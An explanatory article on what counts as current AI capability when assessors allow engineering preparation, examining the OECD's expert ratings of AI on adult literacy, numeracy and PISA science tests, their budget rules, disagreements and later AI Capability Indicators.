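# What counts as current AI capability: techniques that need advance preparation

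## What a capability rating says, and why preparation matters

An AI capability rating describes which tasks artificial intelligence can perform, and how well, at a given date. Some ratings come from running a system on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a numerical score. Others come from asking experts whether AI could pass a test that nobody has yet given it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly high-income countries that advises governments on economic and education policy, produces such ratings. The OECD's *Setting the stage* explains that a government that knows how AI compares with people can better predict which work tasks machines may take over, and can plan schooling accordingly.

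Most ratings amount to a claim that "AI can do X", which can mean at least three things. For example, "AI can read a handwritten tax form" might mean that a system already on the market can do so with no further work. It might mean that engineers could build a system that reads the form well using a known method, such as training an existing model on a few thousand forms, although no system on the market does so yet. Or, if no known method is good enough, it might be a prediction about future research.

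A system's as-released capability is what it does as its maker supplies it. Prepared capability is what engineers could achieve with existing techniques after a stated amount of work, called advance preparation. Prepared capability therefore depends on how much preparation the assessor allows. An assessor can specify this in a counting rule, which sets out which techniques count as current and how much money, staff, computing and time preparation may use. The OECD wrote such a rule for a study that asked computer scientists to rate AI on an adult skills test. According to the OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, the experts were to assume published techniques and a preparation budget of USD 1 million and one year.

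Standard definitions of capability allow for such a rule but don't supply one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real-world use, similarly refers to specified inputs and conditions, and adds that the performance must be reliable. The amount of advance preparation is one of those conditions.

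### Models, systems and the work in between

A model is a program that turns inputs into outputs such as text or predictions, and most current models learn how to do this from data. People usually use a model as part of a system, which combines one or more models with other components. A chatbot, for example, is a model plus a chat window and, usually, filters on its output. A technique is more general than a model or a system. Training a model on examples with known answers is a technique, and a company could use it to build a system that reads tax forms. Experts who rate techniques may therefore be rating systems that nobody has built.

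Fine-tuning, a common kind of preparation, trains an existing model further on examples chosen for a purpose, such as 5,000 scanned tax forms with the correct entries typed beside them. This changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. A scaffold (or harness) is code around the model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure without changing the weights. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a calculator app that a model can use for arithmetic. A scaffold for tax forms might cut each page into boxes, send the boxes to the model one at a time, and reject any result in which the totals don't add up.

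Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. For example, a tester might try twenty wordings of an instruction and keep the one that works best.

Deployment is a separate step, in which an organisation puts a system into operation and, according to *CIRCLE*, resolves the problems of switching over. A tax office has deployed the form reader when its clerks run it on real returns. A system may be capable of a task for years before anyone deploys it, so low use is weak evidence that AI cannot do the task.

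### What "can" means for a model

Philosophers have argued for a century about what it means to say that a person can do something. Harding and Sharadin (2024) extend this debate to AI models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If Kevin fails in a badly lit room, he may still have the skill, since he might succeed in better light. The lighting is a background condition. For a language model, the background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the procedure for picking each successive word from the model's scores, and the scaffold. Changing any of these can change performance a good deal, even though the model stays the same.

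Harding and Sharadin suggest that practitioners roughly define a model as able to do a task if it does the task reliably under some set of background conditions. They find this definition too generous. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model can give the correct answer without doing any addition. Memorised test answers cause the same problem on a larger scale. Harding and Sharadin therefore amend the definition to consider only outputs that are best explained as directed at the task. Their proposed test is that if the model is adding, changing one of the numbers should change its answer, but rephrasing the question should not.

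Even with the amendment, the definition begins with "there exists", so it ignores how much effort it takes to find the right conditions. A prompt that a user finds in five minutes counts, and so does a scaffold that takes twenty engineers a year to build. That may be acceptable to someone who wants to understand the model. It is much less useful to a ministry trying to work out what could reach workplaces soon, because the ministry also needs to know how much effort is required.

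The definition also applies to one model at a time. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and weights, so fine-tuning produces a different model with its own abilities. They would also treat a sufficiently complex scaffold as creating a new model. An assessor who asks what AI can do, rather than what one named model can do, has to consider the fine-tuned model too.

### A notation for the price

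Suppose engineers build the best single system they can from techniques known at date $t$, with money $B$ and time $H$. $B$ covers all project expenses, including staff and computing. The scope $S$ is the range of tasks that this one system must handle to get credit for the capability. Let $R(t, B, H, S)$ be the share of a fixed set of test questions that the system solves.

To make this exact, write $F(t, B, H)$ for the set of all systems that a team could build from those techniques while spending at most $B$ and taking at most $H$. Systems that already exist at date $t$ belong to this set whatever the budget. Write $A(S)$ for the set of systems that meet some stated minimum standard on every kind of task in $S$, and $q(s)$ for the share of the test questions that system $s$ solves. Then

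$$R(t, B, H, S) = \max \{\, q(s) : s \in F(t, B, H) \cap A(S) \,\}$$

with $R$ set to zero if no system qualifies. As-released capability is the case $R(t, 0, 0, S)$.

$R$ cannot fall as the budget grows. A team with more money or time can leave the surplus unspent, so every system in $F(t, B, H)$ is still available to it, and perhaps others. Adding systems to that set cannot lower the maximum. But $R$ describes the best system a team could build, and a real team can spend six months on fine-tuning and end up with something worse than it started with. $R$ is defined as if the team then went back to the released system, which would be the better choice.

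Widening the scope has the opposite effect. If $S'$ includes everything in $S$ and more, any system that meets the standard across $S'$ also meets it across $S$, but some systems that meet it across $S$ will fail on the additions. The wider requirement can only remove candidates, so $R(t, B, H, S') \le R(t, B, H, S)$. This argument is valid only if the test questions stay the same. Suppose a system solves 40 questions out of 100, and the assessor then adds 100 easy questions, all of which the system solves. Its score rises to 140 out of 200, or 70%, although the system has not changed.

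Scope also rules out systems that only store the test answers. A programmer who has the 100 questions could type in the 100 answers in an afternoon and build a system with a perfect score. The OECD's *Setting the stage* discusses the general danger of overfitting, where a system can excel on a test and still fail at tasks that differ only slightly from it. If $S$ covers all forms of the kind the questions come from, a list of stored answers falls below the minimum standard and is excluded from the comparison.

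The date $t$ stays fixed during preparation. A technique invented in the eighth month of a twelve-month project does not count towards $R$ at the starting date, even though the engineers would no doubt use it.

Assessors can observe $R$ directly only in the as-released case, where they could in principle run every existing system. With a positive budget, testing one system that a team has built within the budget shows only that $R$ is at least as high as that system's score. A better system might have been possible within the same budget, so any higher value given for $R$ is an estimate.

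### An invented example

In an invented example, a test has 100 questions about reading forms, and the best released system solves 40. With two weeks of work on a scaffold around the same model, it solves 65. After six months of training on similar forms, it solves 85. The other 15 questions need a method that does not exist at date $t$. Everyone involved expects researchers to find one by a later date $t'$, and expects a system using it to solve the whole test after the same six months of training. The scaffold costs $B_1$ and the six-month project costs $B_2$. Four assessors know and agree on all of this.

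| Assessor | What the assessor counts | In the notation | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Released systems only | $R(t, 0, 0, S)$ | 40% |
| B | Known techniques, two weeks of preparation | $R(t, B_1, \text{2 weeks}, S)$ | 65% |
| C | Known techniques, six months of preparation | $R(t, B_2, \text{6 months}, S)$ | 85% |
| D | Techniques expected by the later date, six months of preparation | $R(t', B_2, \text{6 months}, S)$ | 100% |

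A could truthfully announce that AI fails most of the test, and B that it passes most of it. They expect the same result from every experiment, so no experiment would settle their disagreement, which is about what the word "can" should cover. With the date held at $t$, no budget would raise C's figure above 85%, and only a new technique could. If another assessor allowed C's budget but required the same system to read invoices and medical charts as well, that assessor's figure could be 85% or anything lower. The example doesn't give enough information to determine which.

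Such differences can arise within one organisation. In its adult-skills study, the OECD asks about hypothetical systems that a team might build in a year. Its later AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that compare AI with human abilities such as language and social interaction, instead rate capabilities already demonstrated in the research literature, with expert judgement where tests are missing. As the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains, each scale has five levels, and AI receives the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably at a specific time. The OECD finalised the first set of ratings in November 2024. This approach differs slightly from A's rule, because a published result counts as demonstrated even though a research team may have spent a year preparing the system behind it. The Indicators leave out only preparation that nobody has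 yet carried out, so AI can have a modest level on one of the scales and still get a high mark from experts who are imagining a year of further work.

### Two meanings of elicitation

Writers on AI assessment use "elicitation" for two different activities. One is drawing judgements out of people. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* describes structured expert elicitation as a process for quantifying experts' beliefs according to scientific principles. Health agencies use it when evidence is missing or unsuitable, for example when trials of a cancer drug have measured the time until the disease progresses but not overall survival. The OECD's adult-skills study also elicited expert judgements, using a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give independent ratings, see the group's average, and may then revise. The OECD also let its experts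 talk to one another, reasoning that no single expert could know every relevant system.

In the other activity, the assessor tries to get better performance out of a model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities, calls this capability elicitation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists methods including better prompts, access to tools such as a command line, generating several answers and choosing the best, scaffolds, and groups of model instances that criticise one another's work. AISI says testers who skip elicitation may badly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could get from the same model, since the gains can match those from several times more training compute. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and what it achieves with more elicitation. In the invented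 example, the gap is at least 25 points, the difference between A's figure and B's.

It is harder to say whether the next 20 points, from 65 to 85, also belong to the gap, because they come from training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the model needs explicit training to acquire. On that division, the 20 points are new capability. But *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) treats fine-tuning as something that may either surface an ability the model already had or teach it one it lacked. The second view seems safer here, because a higher score after training does not by itself show which of the two happened. Either way, the total for a rating of prepared capability is the same, since six months of training with a known technique falls within C's budget.

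Capability elicitation produces a working system, which gives a lower bound on $R$, while expert elicitation produces an estimate of $R$ itself, including for budgets that nobody has spent. In both, somebody has to decide how much preparation to allow, because the tester has to stop improving the scaffold at some point and the expert has to know how much engineering to imagine. If the instructions give no figure, each expert will assume their own. If A, B, C and D sat on such a panel, their average rating would be 72.5%, which matches none of the four counting rules. Each could see from the average that others had given different ratings, but they would have to discuss their assumptions to find out why.

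## The OECD rule: published techniques, one year and USD 1 million

A 2016 pilot study was the first in which the OECD told experts how much engineering to assume. *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (Elliott, 2017) describes the study, which aimed to find out which questions on an adult skills test computers could answer and what that might mean for workers. Elliott focused on techniques that researchers had demonstrated but employers had not yet widely applied. Nobody had built a system to take this test, so the experts had to imagine one, and it had to be roughly the same for all of them.

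The experts therefore worked within two limits, set out in the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023). They could consider only "current" techniques, meaning available techniques that the research literature covers sufficiently. They also had to assume that adapting those techniques to the test would cost no more than USD 1 million and take no more than one year. The instructions for a follow-up study in 2021 called this a "reasonable advance preparation" by a research team. In the notation above, the experts were estimating $R(t, \text{USD 1 million}, \text{1 year}, S)$. In the follow-up, the OECD also fixed the scope $S$ by asking the experts to imagine one system that would take the whole literacy test and another that would take the whole numeracy test.

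The preparation the OECD allowed included training a system on relevant examples and writing in information about special vocabulary or how charts and tables work. The rule did not allow inventing a new kind of system. A method that every textbook covers clearly qualifies, but the word "sufficiently" leaves some room for judgement about a method from a single recent paper.

The OECD later loosened the rule. After the first round of the follow-up, the experts said that USD 1 million was too little and proposed a budget the size of a major commercial AI project's. They also pointed out that some questions require the test-taker to click on an answer, which a computer can fail to do for reasons unrelated to reading or arithmetic. In later rounds, the OECD used the larger budget and let experts assume that someone had converted the questions into a convenient format. The USD 1 million figure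 therefore applies to the pilot and to the first round of the follow-up, which includes all of the literacy ratings.

### The test and the experts

The test is the Survey of Adult Skills, which the OECD runs under its Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC). About 250,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 39 countries and economies took it in its first cycle, between 2011 and 2018. The literacy part has 57 questions about texts such as job postings, emails and newspaper articles. The numeracy part has 56 questions about things like household budgets and statistics in the media. The pilot also covered a third part, on solving problems with computers.

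PIAAC places questions and people on the same 500-point scale. A question's difficulty score is based on how many people get it right, and a person with the same score has a 67% chance of answering it correctly. The OECD divides the scale into six levels, from "below Level 1" to Level 5. Readers can therefore compare AI with, say, a typical Level 3 adult, which an ordinary AI benchmark does not allow.

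However, a test for people can mislead when it is used to assess a machine. One numeracy question shows a package of bottles and asks how many there are. Most adults find it easy, but the experts gave AI its lowest rating on this question. A machine can count easily, but it has trouble recognizing the bottles because the packaging hides much of each one. The low rating therefore reflects object recognition, which the numeracy test is not meant to measure.

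The pilot involved eleven computer scientists from fields including language processing, computer vision and commonsense reasoning. They read the questions in advance and rated them at a two-day meeting. Six of them returned for the follow-up in December 2021, along with five new experts. The group disagreed so much about numeracy that the OECD recruited four specialists in mathematical reasoning, who rated that part again in September 2022.

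### From ratings to a percentage

In the pilot, the experts answered Yes, Maybe or No to whether AI could solve each question. Some used Maybe when they did not know, and others used it to mean a weak Yes. In the follow-up, the OECD asked how confident they were that AI could do the task, with options of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% and "Don't know".

The main results use a majority rule. The OECD counts answers of 0% and 25% as No and 75% and 100% as Yes, and ignores the rest. AI gets credit for a question if most of the counted votes are Yes. The OECD drops questions with a tied vote, and AI's score is the share of the remaining questions for which it gets credit.

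For example, suppose that five of eleven experts choose 75%, four choose 0% and two choose 50%. The vote is five to four, so AI gets full credit for the question. The OECD also calculates a version that weights votes by confidence. In that version, the five Yes votes count for 3.75 and the four No votes for 4, so AI gets no credit. A plain average of the eleven answers would be 43%. The majority rule gives a score that readers can compare with human test scores, but it can turn a nearly even split into a definite answer.

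### The argument for counting preparation

The OECD's reasons for rating imaginary systems amount to the following argument:

1. Nobody builds AI systems to take the adult skills test, so a rating of released systems would partly measure what companies had found worth building.
2. Adapting a known technique to new tasks is ordinary engineering, so if that work would turn a failure into a success, the failure does not show a limit of the technique.
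3. Governments need to know about a capability before it spreads through workplaces, because education takes a long time to change.
4. A rating for governments should therefore count what a team could build from known techniques with a limited amount of work.

The follow-up study produced good evidence that commercial interest affects what released systems can do. According to the OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy*, the experts expected existing systems to do worse on the numeracy questions than on the literacy questions because researchers and investors had given such tasks less attention, not because the questions were inherently harder for AI. A rating of released systems would therefore have understated AI's ability in numeracy.

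This consideration has weakened as companies have released general-purpose models. These models can attempt almost any written question, so an assessor can run the test and has less need to imagine a tailored system. But if a model fails, the assessor still doesn't know whether a few months of work would have fixed the problem.

Whether adaptation counts as ordinary engineering depends on how much one system has to do. The experts generally agreed that a system trained on enough similar questions could solve most of the literacy questions as isolated problems. One of these questions includes two bar charts that rank ten countries, and asks which two countries fall within a given range. Reading charts was still difficult for AI in 2021, but some experts thought that a team could train a system to do it within the budget. (The team would have to collect or write its own practice material, since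 the whole test has only 113 questions.)

A single system for the entire literacy test was more controversial. The optimists thought a budget of more than USD 10 million would be enough to build one. The pessimists thought money was not the obstacle and the field needed major advances in language processing. The experts had to judge for themselves whether the system required only engineering or also new research, and they reached different conclusions. This disagreement doesn't refute the argument for counting preparation, since an expert who believes known techniques cannot do the job should give a low rating.

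The argument for early notice is that technology spreads slowly. Elliott cites studies showing that new production technologies often take a decade or more to come into wide use, and some never do. The economy of 2016 reflected computer techniques from several decades earlier. A ministry that waited to see AI in workplaces would learn about it late, when children were already being taught the old curriculum.

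Most of this early notice, though, comes from counting research techniques at all, since one extra year of preparation is short compared with decades of adoption. The year mainly makes the adult skills test usable as a yardstick, because without it the answer for many questions would be that nobody had tried AI on them. The notice also concerns what is possible, so a government would be wrong to read the ratings as a forecast of what employers will do.

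The argument supports allowing some preparation, but it would apply equally to a budget half as large as USD 1 million or ten times as large. The OECD described its limits as rough criteria and was willing to replace the budget after one round, which suggests that it did not attach much importance to the exact amount. The amount does matter when comparing the ratings with other estimates, because some experts thought that a tenfold increase would change the answer.

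### Rating a system that nobody can run

The main objection to the rule is that nobody can test a hypothetical system. If an expert claims that a released model can answer a question, anyone with access to the model can check. To check the OECD's ratings, someone would have to spend a year and USD 1 million preparing for a test with no commercial value. Success would settle the matter, but if the system failed, a defender of the ratings could say that a better team would have succeeded.

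The OECD's experts got no feedback on their judgements, because nobody went on to build the systems they had imagined. People can make useful judgements about things that nobody has built, as a good contractor does when quoting a roughly accurate price for a bridge. But contractors find out what their bridges actually cost and can correct their next quote.

Discussion among the experts did little to make up for this. The OECD let the 11 experts in the follow-up change their ratings after a four-hour meeting, and none of them did. They answered "Maybe" or "Don't know" in 20% of literacy ratings and 12% of numeracy ratings. The lower share for numeracy doesn't indicate better knowledge, since the experts who sounded more certain also contradicted one another more.

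The OECD's results allow two indirect checks on the ratings. The ratings should rise when the field makes progress, and they should not be lower than what existing models already achieve.

### What the experts concluded

For the pilot's main result, Elliott compared the experts' ratings with the skills that people in OECD countries use in their jobs. About 62% of workers used the PIAAC skills daily at a proficiency that computers were close to reproducing. Another 13% used them daily at a higher level than computers, and the remaining 25% did not use them daily. About five in six daily users therefore had no clear advantage over computers in these skills.

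Elliott did not predict that 62% of workers would lose their jobs, because most jobs also require abilities the test does not cover, such as physical movement, social interaction and common sense. The comparison was also with systems that a team could have built in 2016, so Elliott expected the full economic effects to take several decades.

The follow-up found large progress in literacy. By the majority rule, AI could solve 55% of the questions in 2016 and 80% in 2021. The 2021 figure leaves out three questions on which the experts were evenly split, and represents about 43 of the remaining 54. Counting all three as failures would give a score of 75% on the full test, and counting them as successes would give 81%.

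The table gives the follow-up results by difficulty. The adult figures are for a person with average literacy.

| Question difficulty | Literacy questions | AI in literacy, 2021 | Average adult in literacy | Numeracy questions | AI in numeracy, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 7 | 100% | 90% | 9 | 67% |
| Level 2 | 15 | 93% | 68% | 21 | 75% |
| Level 3 | 23 | about 70% | 43% | 20 | 63% |
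| Level 4 and above | 12 | 70% | 20% | 6 | 40% |

The system the experts imagined does about as well in literacy as an adult at Level 3. Only around 10% of adults in the participating OECD countries are above that level. The experts disagreed more than the 80% figure suggests, with individual average ratings ranging from 46% to 100%. Still, when the OECD required a two-thirds majority, 48 of the 57 questions met this stricter standard, and the results changed little except on the hardest questions.

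The numeracy ratings, by contrast, fell between 2016 and 2021–22, by 16 percentage points on Level 3 questions and by 35 points on questions at Level 4 and above. Taken literally, this would mean that AI got worse at arithmetic during five years of rapid progress.

The fall cannot mean that AI became less capable if the rule stayed the same. Techniques in the literature in 2016 were still there in 2021, so a team with the same budget could have built the same systems, and possibly better ones. $R(t, B, H, S)$ therefore cannot fall as $t$ increases, provided that the questions and the scope stay fixed and the money still buys the same work. The budget changed only once, when it increased in the second round. The fall must therefore come from the ratings.

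The experts mostly split into optimists and pessimists, largely because they disagreed about how general the system should be, and a single vote often decided whether AI got credit for a question. They reached a two-thirds majority on only 18 of the 56 questions. At Level 4 and above, only five questions had any majority, so the 40% in the table is two of those five questions.

If a change in the ratings can make numeracy appear to fall, it could also have produced part of the rise in literacy. Five of the 11 experts were new, and the answer scale had changed. But the experts disagreed much less about literacy, and the rise fits the release of large language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 between the two studies. A rise is therefore credible, though the exact figure of 25 points is less so.

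### School science and the larger panel

In 2022, the OECD ran a third study using 20 science questions it had already made public from its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds. Twelve experts from the earlier panels read the questions, rated them, and then met to discuss the results. The OECD also approached 189 other computer scientists, and 33 of them completed the survey without any contact with one another.

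This time the OECD averaged the experts' confidence instead of counting votes. Across the whole test, the experts were on average 61% confident that AI could solve a science question. The 80% for literacy is the share of questions that a majority of experts expected AI to solve, so the two figures do not show that AI was worse at science.

| Question difficulty | Twelve experts from earlier panels | Larger group |
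|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 78% | 73% |
| Levels 3 and 4 | 62% | 53% |
| Levels 5 and 6 | 56% | 45% |

The larger group was somewhat less confident, especially about hard questions, but followed the same pattern. The OECD concluded that it could rely on small panels, since recruiting many experts was difficult and expensive and added little. The similarity shows that the result does not depend heavily on who is on the panel, but both groups could share the same mistaken idea of what a year of preparation would achieve.

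### The check against GPT-3.5

In 2023, the OECD had researchers give PISA questions to GPT-3.5, the language model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The experts had also rated 16 of the science questions, and the model solved 12 of those 16, including all the ones at Levels 1 and 2.

The experts had given high ratings to 11 of the 12 questions that GPT-3.5 solved, and 47% to the other one. Of the four questions that the model failed, they had rated only two above 50%, at 55% and 62%. If a rating above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the experts were right about 13 of the 16 questions. The OECD took this as a sign that experts can correctly assess the state of the art, despite their uncertainty.

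Getting 13 out of 16 predictions right is weaker evidence than it sounds, because predicting success on every question would have got 12 right. With so few questions, a difference of one is negligible. The questions were also public, so some may have been in GPT-3.5's training data.

The experts were to assume a large project to adapt AI to the test, but the researchers tested GPT-3.5 on PISA without any such preparation. When the model solved a question that the experts had rated at 47%, the rating was too low, because preparation can only add to what a released model can do. But the experts may not have been wrong about the two questions that they thought AI would likely solve and the model failed, since a prepared system might have solved them.

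So the comparison can reveal only ratings that are too low. It gives some reassurance about those, as only one of the 12 solved questions had a rating below 50%. To look for ratings that are too high, the OECD would have needed to pay a team to work on the questions that GPT-3.5 failed, and the rule was designed to avoid that expense.

### Projections for 2026 and later tests

The OECD also asked its experts to predict what AI would be able to do in ten years in the pilot and in five years in the follow-up, so both sets of predictions were for 2026. It shortened the period because researchers are used to projecting their own work three to five years ahead when they apply for grants. The experts in the follow-up made a separate prediction for every question, and the OECD lists these predictions in supplementary tables.

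In the September 2022 round, the four specialists in mathematical reasoning agreed that AI could not yet solve the numeracy test but would soon be able to. Even the specialist who gave the lowest ratings thought this would probably happen within a year.

These predictions, unlike the ratings of imaginary systems, can be tested when the date arrives. The most direct test would be to run current models on the same 113 questions. If the models solved them without preparation, that would confirm an optimistic prediction, but failure would again leave open what preparation might achieve.

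The OECD's direct tests of language models used PISA instead. According to *Putting AI to the test*, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than the average student in reading and science. In mathematics, GPT-3.5 solved 35% of the questions and GPT-4 solved 40% in March 2023, compared with 51% for students. The specialists had predicted rapid success in numeracy about six months earlier. These results do not refute that prediction, because the questions were different, the year was not over, and the models had no special preparation.

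The figures also vary between the OECD's own accounts. Schleicher's *ChatGPT and PISA* reports a rise from 28% to 46% in mathematics and from 65% to 85% in science over the year to March 2023. Both accounts show improvement, but the gain in mathematics is 18 points in Schleicher's and 5 in the other. Even when testers run an existing model, they therefore need to describe which version and which questions they used.

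Many of the numeracy questions that divided the experts involve pictures, tables or graphs, which a text-only test of a language model leaves out. *PISA-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, is built from 122 publicly available PISA questions with images, all from 2012 or earlier. In one, the test-taker has to count dice as seen from above. Such a benchmark is closer to the mixed formats of the numeracy test, but models are more likely to have already seen questions this old.

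### The 2025 Indicators

The OECD changed its approach after these studies, having found that the process took a lot of time and that experts often disagreed, particularly on subjects AI researchers had paid little attention to. In *Project goals, constraints and next steps*, Elliott argues that a workable method should use the many existing benchmarks and formal evaluations of AI. The new approach led to the AI Capability Indicators, the scales of demonstrated performance described earlier, which the OECD published in June 2025.

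The Indicators set a stricter standard for performance than the earlier studies, since a system must reliably show most aspects of a level to be rated at that level. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates AI at Level 2 or 3 out of 5 on all nine scales. Language models only just reach Level 3 in language, because they still make up facts and have trouble with analytical reasoning.

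The vision scale illustrates the difference between the two rules. The experts knew of a few vision systems with some Level 4 abilities, but none was reliable enough to get the rating, so AI stayed at Level 3. An expert using the 2016 rule would also have had to judge whether a team could make such a system reliable within a year. If so, AI would have deserved the Level 4 rating. Under the Indicators, AI gets that rating only after someone has built a reliable system.

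Even a research prototype can raise an OECD rating if it performs reliably enough. On the creativity scale, the OECD awards Level 3 because of AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google's researchers that found surprising strategies, while it puts language models at Level 2. The ratings therefore describe the best that the field has achieved on each scale, possibly with a different system for each. The reliability requirement differs from technology readiness levels, which engineers use to record how close a technology is to practical use.

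Rating only demonstrated performance avoids the problem of systems that nobody can run, but it gives governments less warning. The OECD intends to provide that warning separately by having expert groups study major research plans and identify abilities that AI lacks but may soon acquire, with the first attempt planned for 2026. It also planned a monthly survey of experts on AI capabilities. Separating ratings from forecasts makes it easier to tell which statements describe existing systems. The OECD could still miss capabilities that need a year of engineering rather than a breakthrough, if nobody has had a reason to pay for that work.

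The ratings date from November 2024 and also age quickly. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* left later reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, for the next edition and scheduled updated scales for early 2026. In May 2026, the OECD published a measure that compares the Indicators with the requirements of different occupations to show how AI may affect work over the next 5 to 10 years. In June 2026, the project's web page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed this measure as the newest publication and did not yet list any new ratings.

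## Why experts given the same rule disagreed

Within each round of the OECD's numeracy study, the experts worked from the same instructions, yet their average ratings covered almost the entire scale from 0% to 100%. Much of this disagreement was about how to read the instructions rather than about AI. The experts differed over how many kinds of task the imagined system had to handle, what the budget could buy, and whether progress they expected during the preparation year counted. Two people who agree about the technology can give opposite ratings if they read any of these points differently.

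### How far apart the ratings were

The OECD measured the spread by averaging each expert's ratings across a test and taking the standard deviation of those averages. In numeracy, it was 22.3 percentage points in the 2016 pilot, 35.1 among the 11 experts of December 2021, and 24.0 among the four specialists in mathematical reasoning who rated the test again in September 2022. In literacy and school science, it stayed between 14.5 and 17.3.

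If the experts' averages had been spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the standard deviation would have been about 29. The 2021 figure is higher because many of the averages were close to 0% or 100%. For example, four experts at 10%, four at 90% and three at 50% would give a standard deviation of about 35.

The OECD's publications give different counts of the opposing camps. The methodology chapter describes four pessimists and four optimists among the 11 experts of the first round. The results chapter covers all 15 experts from both rounds and reports five with averages of 0–20% and four with averages of 80–100%. *Volume 2* also reports five against four, but for the first round alone. The two chapters' counts are consistent if one of the five low raters was a specialist from the second round. In that case, *Volume 2* may contain an error, or it may define "negative" more loosely. The results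 chapter and *Volume 2* also differ on the second round. Both describe one of the four specialists as very negative and two as in the middle, but the results chapter describes the fourth as mostly positive and *Volume 2* as mostly negative.

The table shows how many questions had a two-thirds majority, depending on how the OECD counted the votes.

| How the OECD counted votes | Literacy (57 questions) | Numeracy (56 questions) |
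|---|---|---|
| Every Yes or No counts fully, "Maybe" left out | 48 | 18 |
| Less certain votes count less, "Maybe" left out | 30 | 3 |
| Less certain votes count less, "Maybe" is half a Yes | 42 | 8 |

Of the 18 numeracy questions in the first row, 11 were at Level 2 and only one was among the six hardest. Every numeracy question, even the easiest, received both confident Yes and confident No ratings.

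### One question or the whole test

Item 20, a numeracy question that divided the experts, shows a salesperson's log of the miles she drives on work trips. The test-taker must calculate her expenses for the last trip by multiplying the miles by a rate per mile and adding a fixed daily amount. With invented figures of 200 miles, USD 0.50 a mile and USD 40 for the day, the answer would be USD 140.

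Some experts gave the question high ratings, arguing that a team could fine-tune a general question-answering system on enough similar tables. Others accepted that this might work for the logbook but gave low ratings because they doubted that one system could solve this question and all the others on the test. Both groups could therefore have expected the same result from an experiment with logbooks.

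In the notation used earlier, the optimists asked whether any system in $F(t, B, H)$ answers the question, while the pessimists also required that system to belong to $A(S)$, the set of systems that meet a minimum standard across the whole test. An expert who thinks nobody could build a system in $A(S)$ yet has to rate every question low, however simple. This would explain how an expert's ratings could average under 20% on a test whose easiest questions involve counting and adding whole numbers. It may also explain why the panel's numeracy scores varied so little between the easiest questions and those at Level 3, since neither camp's ratings would depend much on the individual question.

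Item 15, the literacy question with the two bar charts, led to a similar argument. A person has to choose the right chart from its title, find the bars within the stated range and read off the two countries. They don't need to read the accompanying newspaper article.

The experts split evenly on several questions with graphs. The optimists said that a team could train a system on similar charts within one year and a budget of USD 1 million. The pessimists replied that no general system could yet answer arithmetic questions in ordinary language while also handling graphs, images and other formats, and that building one would take breakthroughs well beyond that budget. Both claims could be true, because the optimists were considering only charts while the pessimists were considering everything on the test.

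The written instructions favored the pessimists' reading, because they asked for one system per test. But the experts also had different ideas of what one system might look like, and in discussing numeracy they focused on three designs:

- One of the optimists suggested training a separate system for each type of question and adding a classifier, a program that recognizes the type and passes the question to the right system. The experts thought that this was already possible with enough training data, but that it would work only on this test and would break if the tasks changed slightly.
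- An expert with ratings near the middle suggested engineering separate components for more general abilities, such as language understanding, analogical reasoning, image processing and problem solving.
- Some of the low raters had in mind a multimodal system, which takes in both text and images, trained on many types of task together. Joint training should make a system more general, but researchers were still developing it, so these experts gave low ratings.

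The classifier design arguably satisfies the instruction to imagine one system, since a user would see a single program that takes any question on the test and returns an answer. An expert who rejects it has to add a requirement, such as that the system must also solve similar questions that are not on the test. The classifier might meet the standard if the scope is the 56 numeracy questions, but it would probably fail if the scope is every numeracy task that adults come across. Experts disagreed about literacy in the same way. Some thought matching the wording of a question to a passage would be enough to find many of the answers, while others thought a system for the whole test and similar tasks would have to interpret what the text means.

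The OECD tried to clarify the scope for the second round. It gave four specialists a description of the skills tested and nine sample questions, and asked them to outline a system before rating how well it would do. They found the scope clear, and their ratings were closer together than those of the first 11 experts. This is weak evidence that the new instructions helped, because the two groups were different people with different budgets, and a standard deviation based on four people is imprecise. In the science study, experts with the new instructions disagreed fairly little, but so did the literacy raters with the old ones. The science and literacy tests consist mostly of text, so the variety of tables, maps and pictures in the numeracy test may have mattered as much as the wording of the instructions.

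*Eliciting expert knowledge* (Baret, Révai and colleagues, 2023), which describes the OECD's survey methods, suggests another reason for the disagreement. A specialist in language processing may not know about recent advances in computer vision, and may therefore underrate AI's ability to answer questions with pictures. Better instructions could not resolve this disagreement, because it would be about the technology.

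Baret and colleagues also report that experts often explained in meetings how they would change their ratings now that they understood the task better. None of them revised their answers, so the published ratings still contain misunderstandings that the discussion had cleared up.

### What a larger budget changes

Some optimists wanted more than USD 10 million for a literacy system, while some pessimists thought that money was not the obstacle. Strictly speaking, the two groups agreed about USD 1 million, because neither position implies that this amount would pay for a system for the whole test. The positions lead to different ratings only if the budget is larger, so raising it could increase disagreement even if every expert follows the instructions exactly.

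For the four specialists and the science study, the OECD replaced the USD 1 million with an effort the size of "a major commercial AI development project". This wording is more realistic, because experts may well know what companies spend on such projects. But it gives no figure, so each expert has to supply one. That figure will also change as the industry grows, which makes ratings from different years harder to compare.

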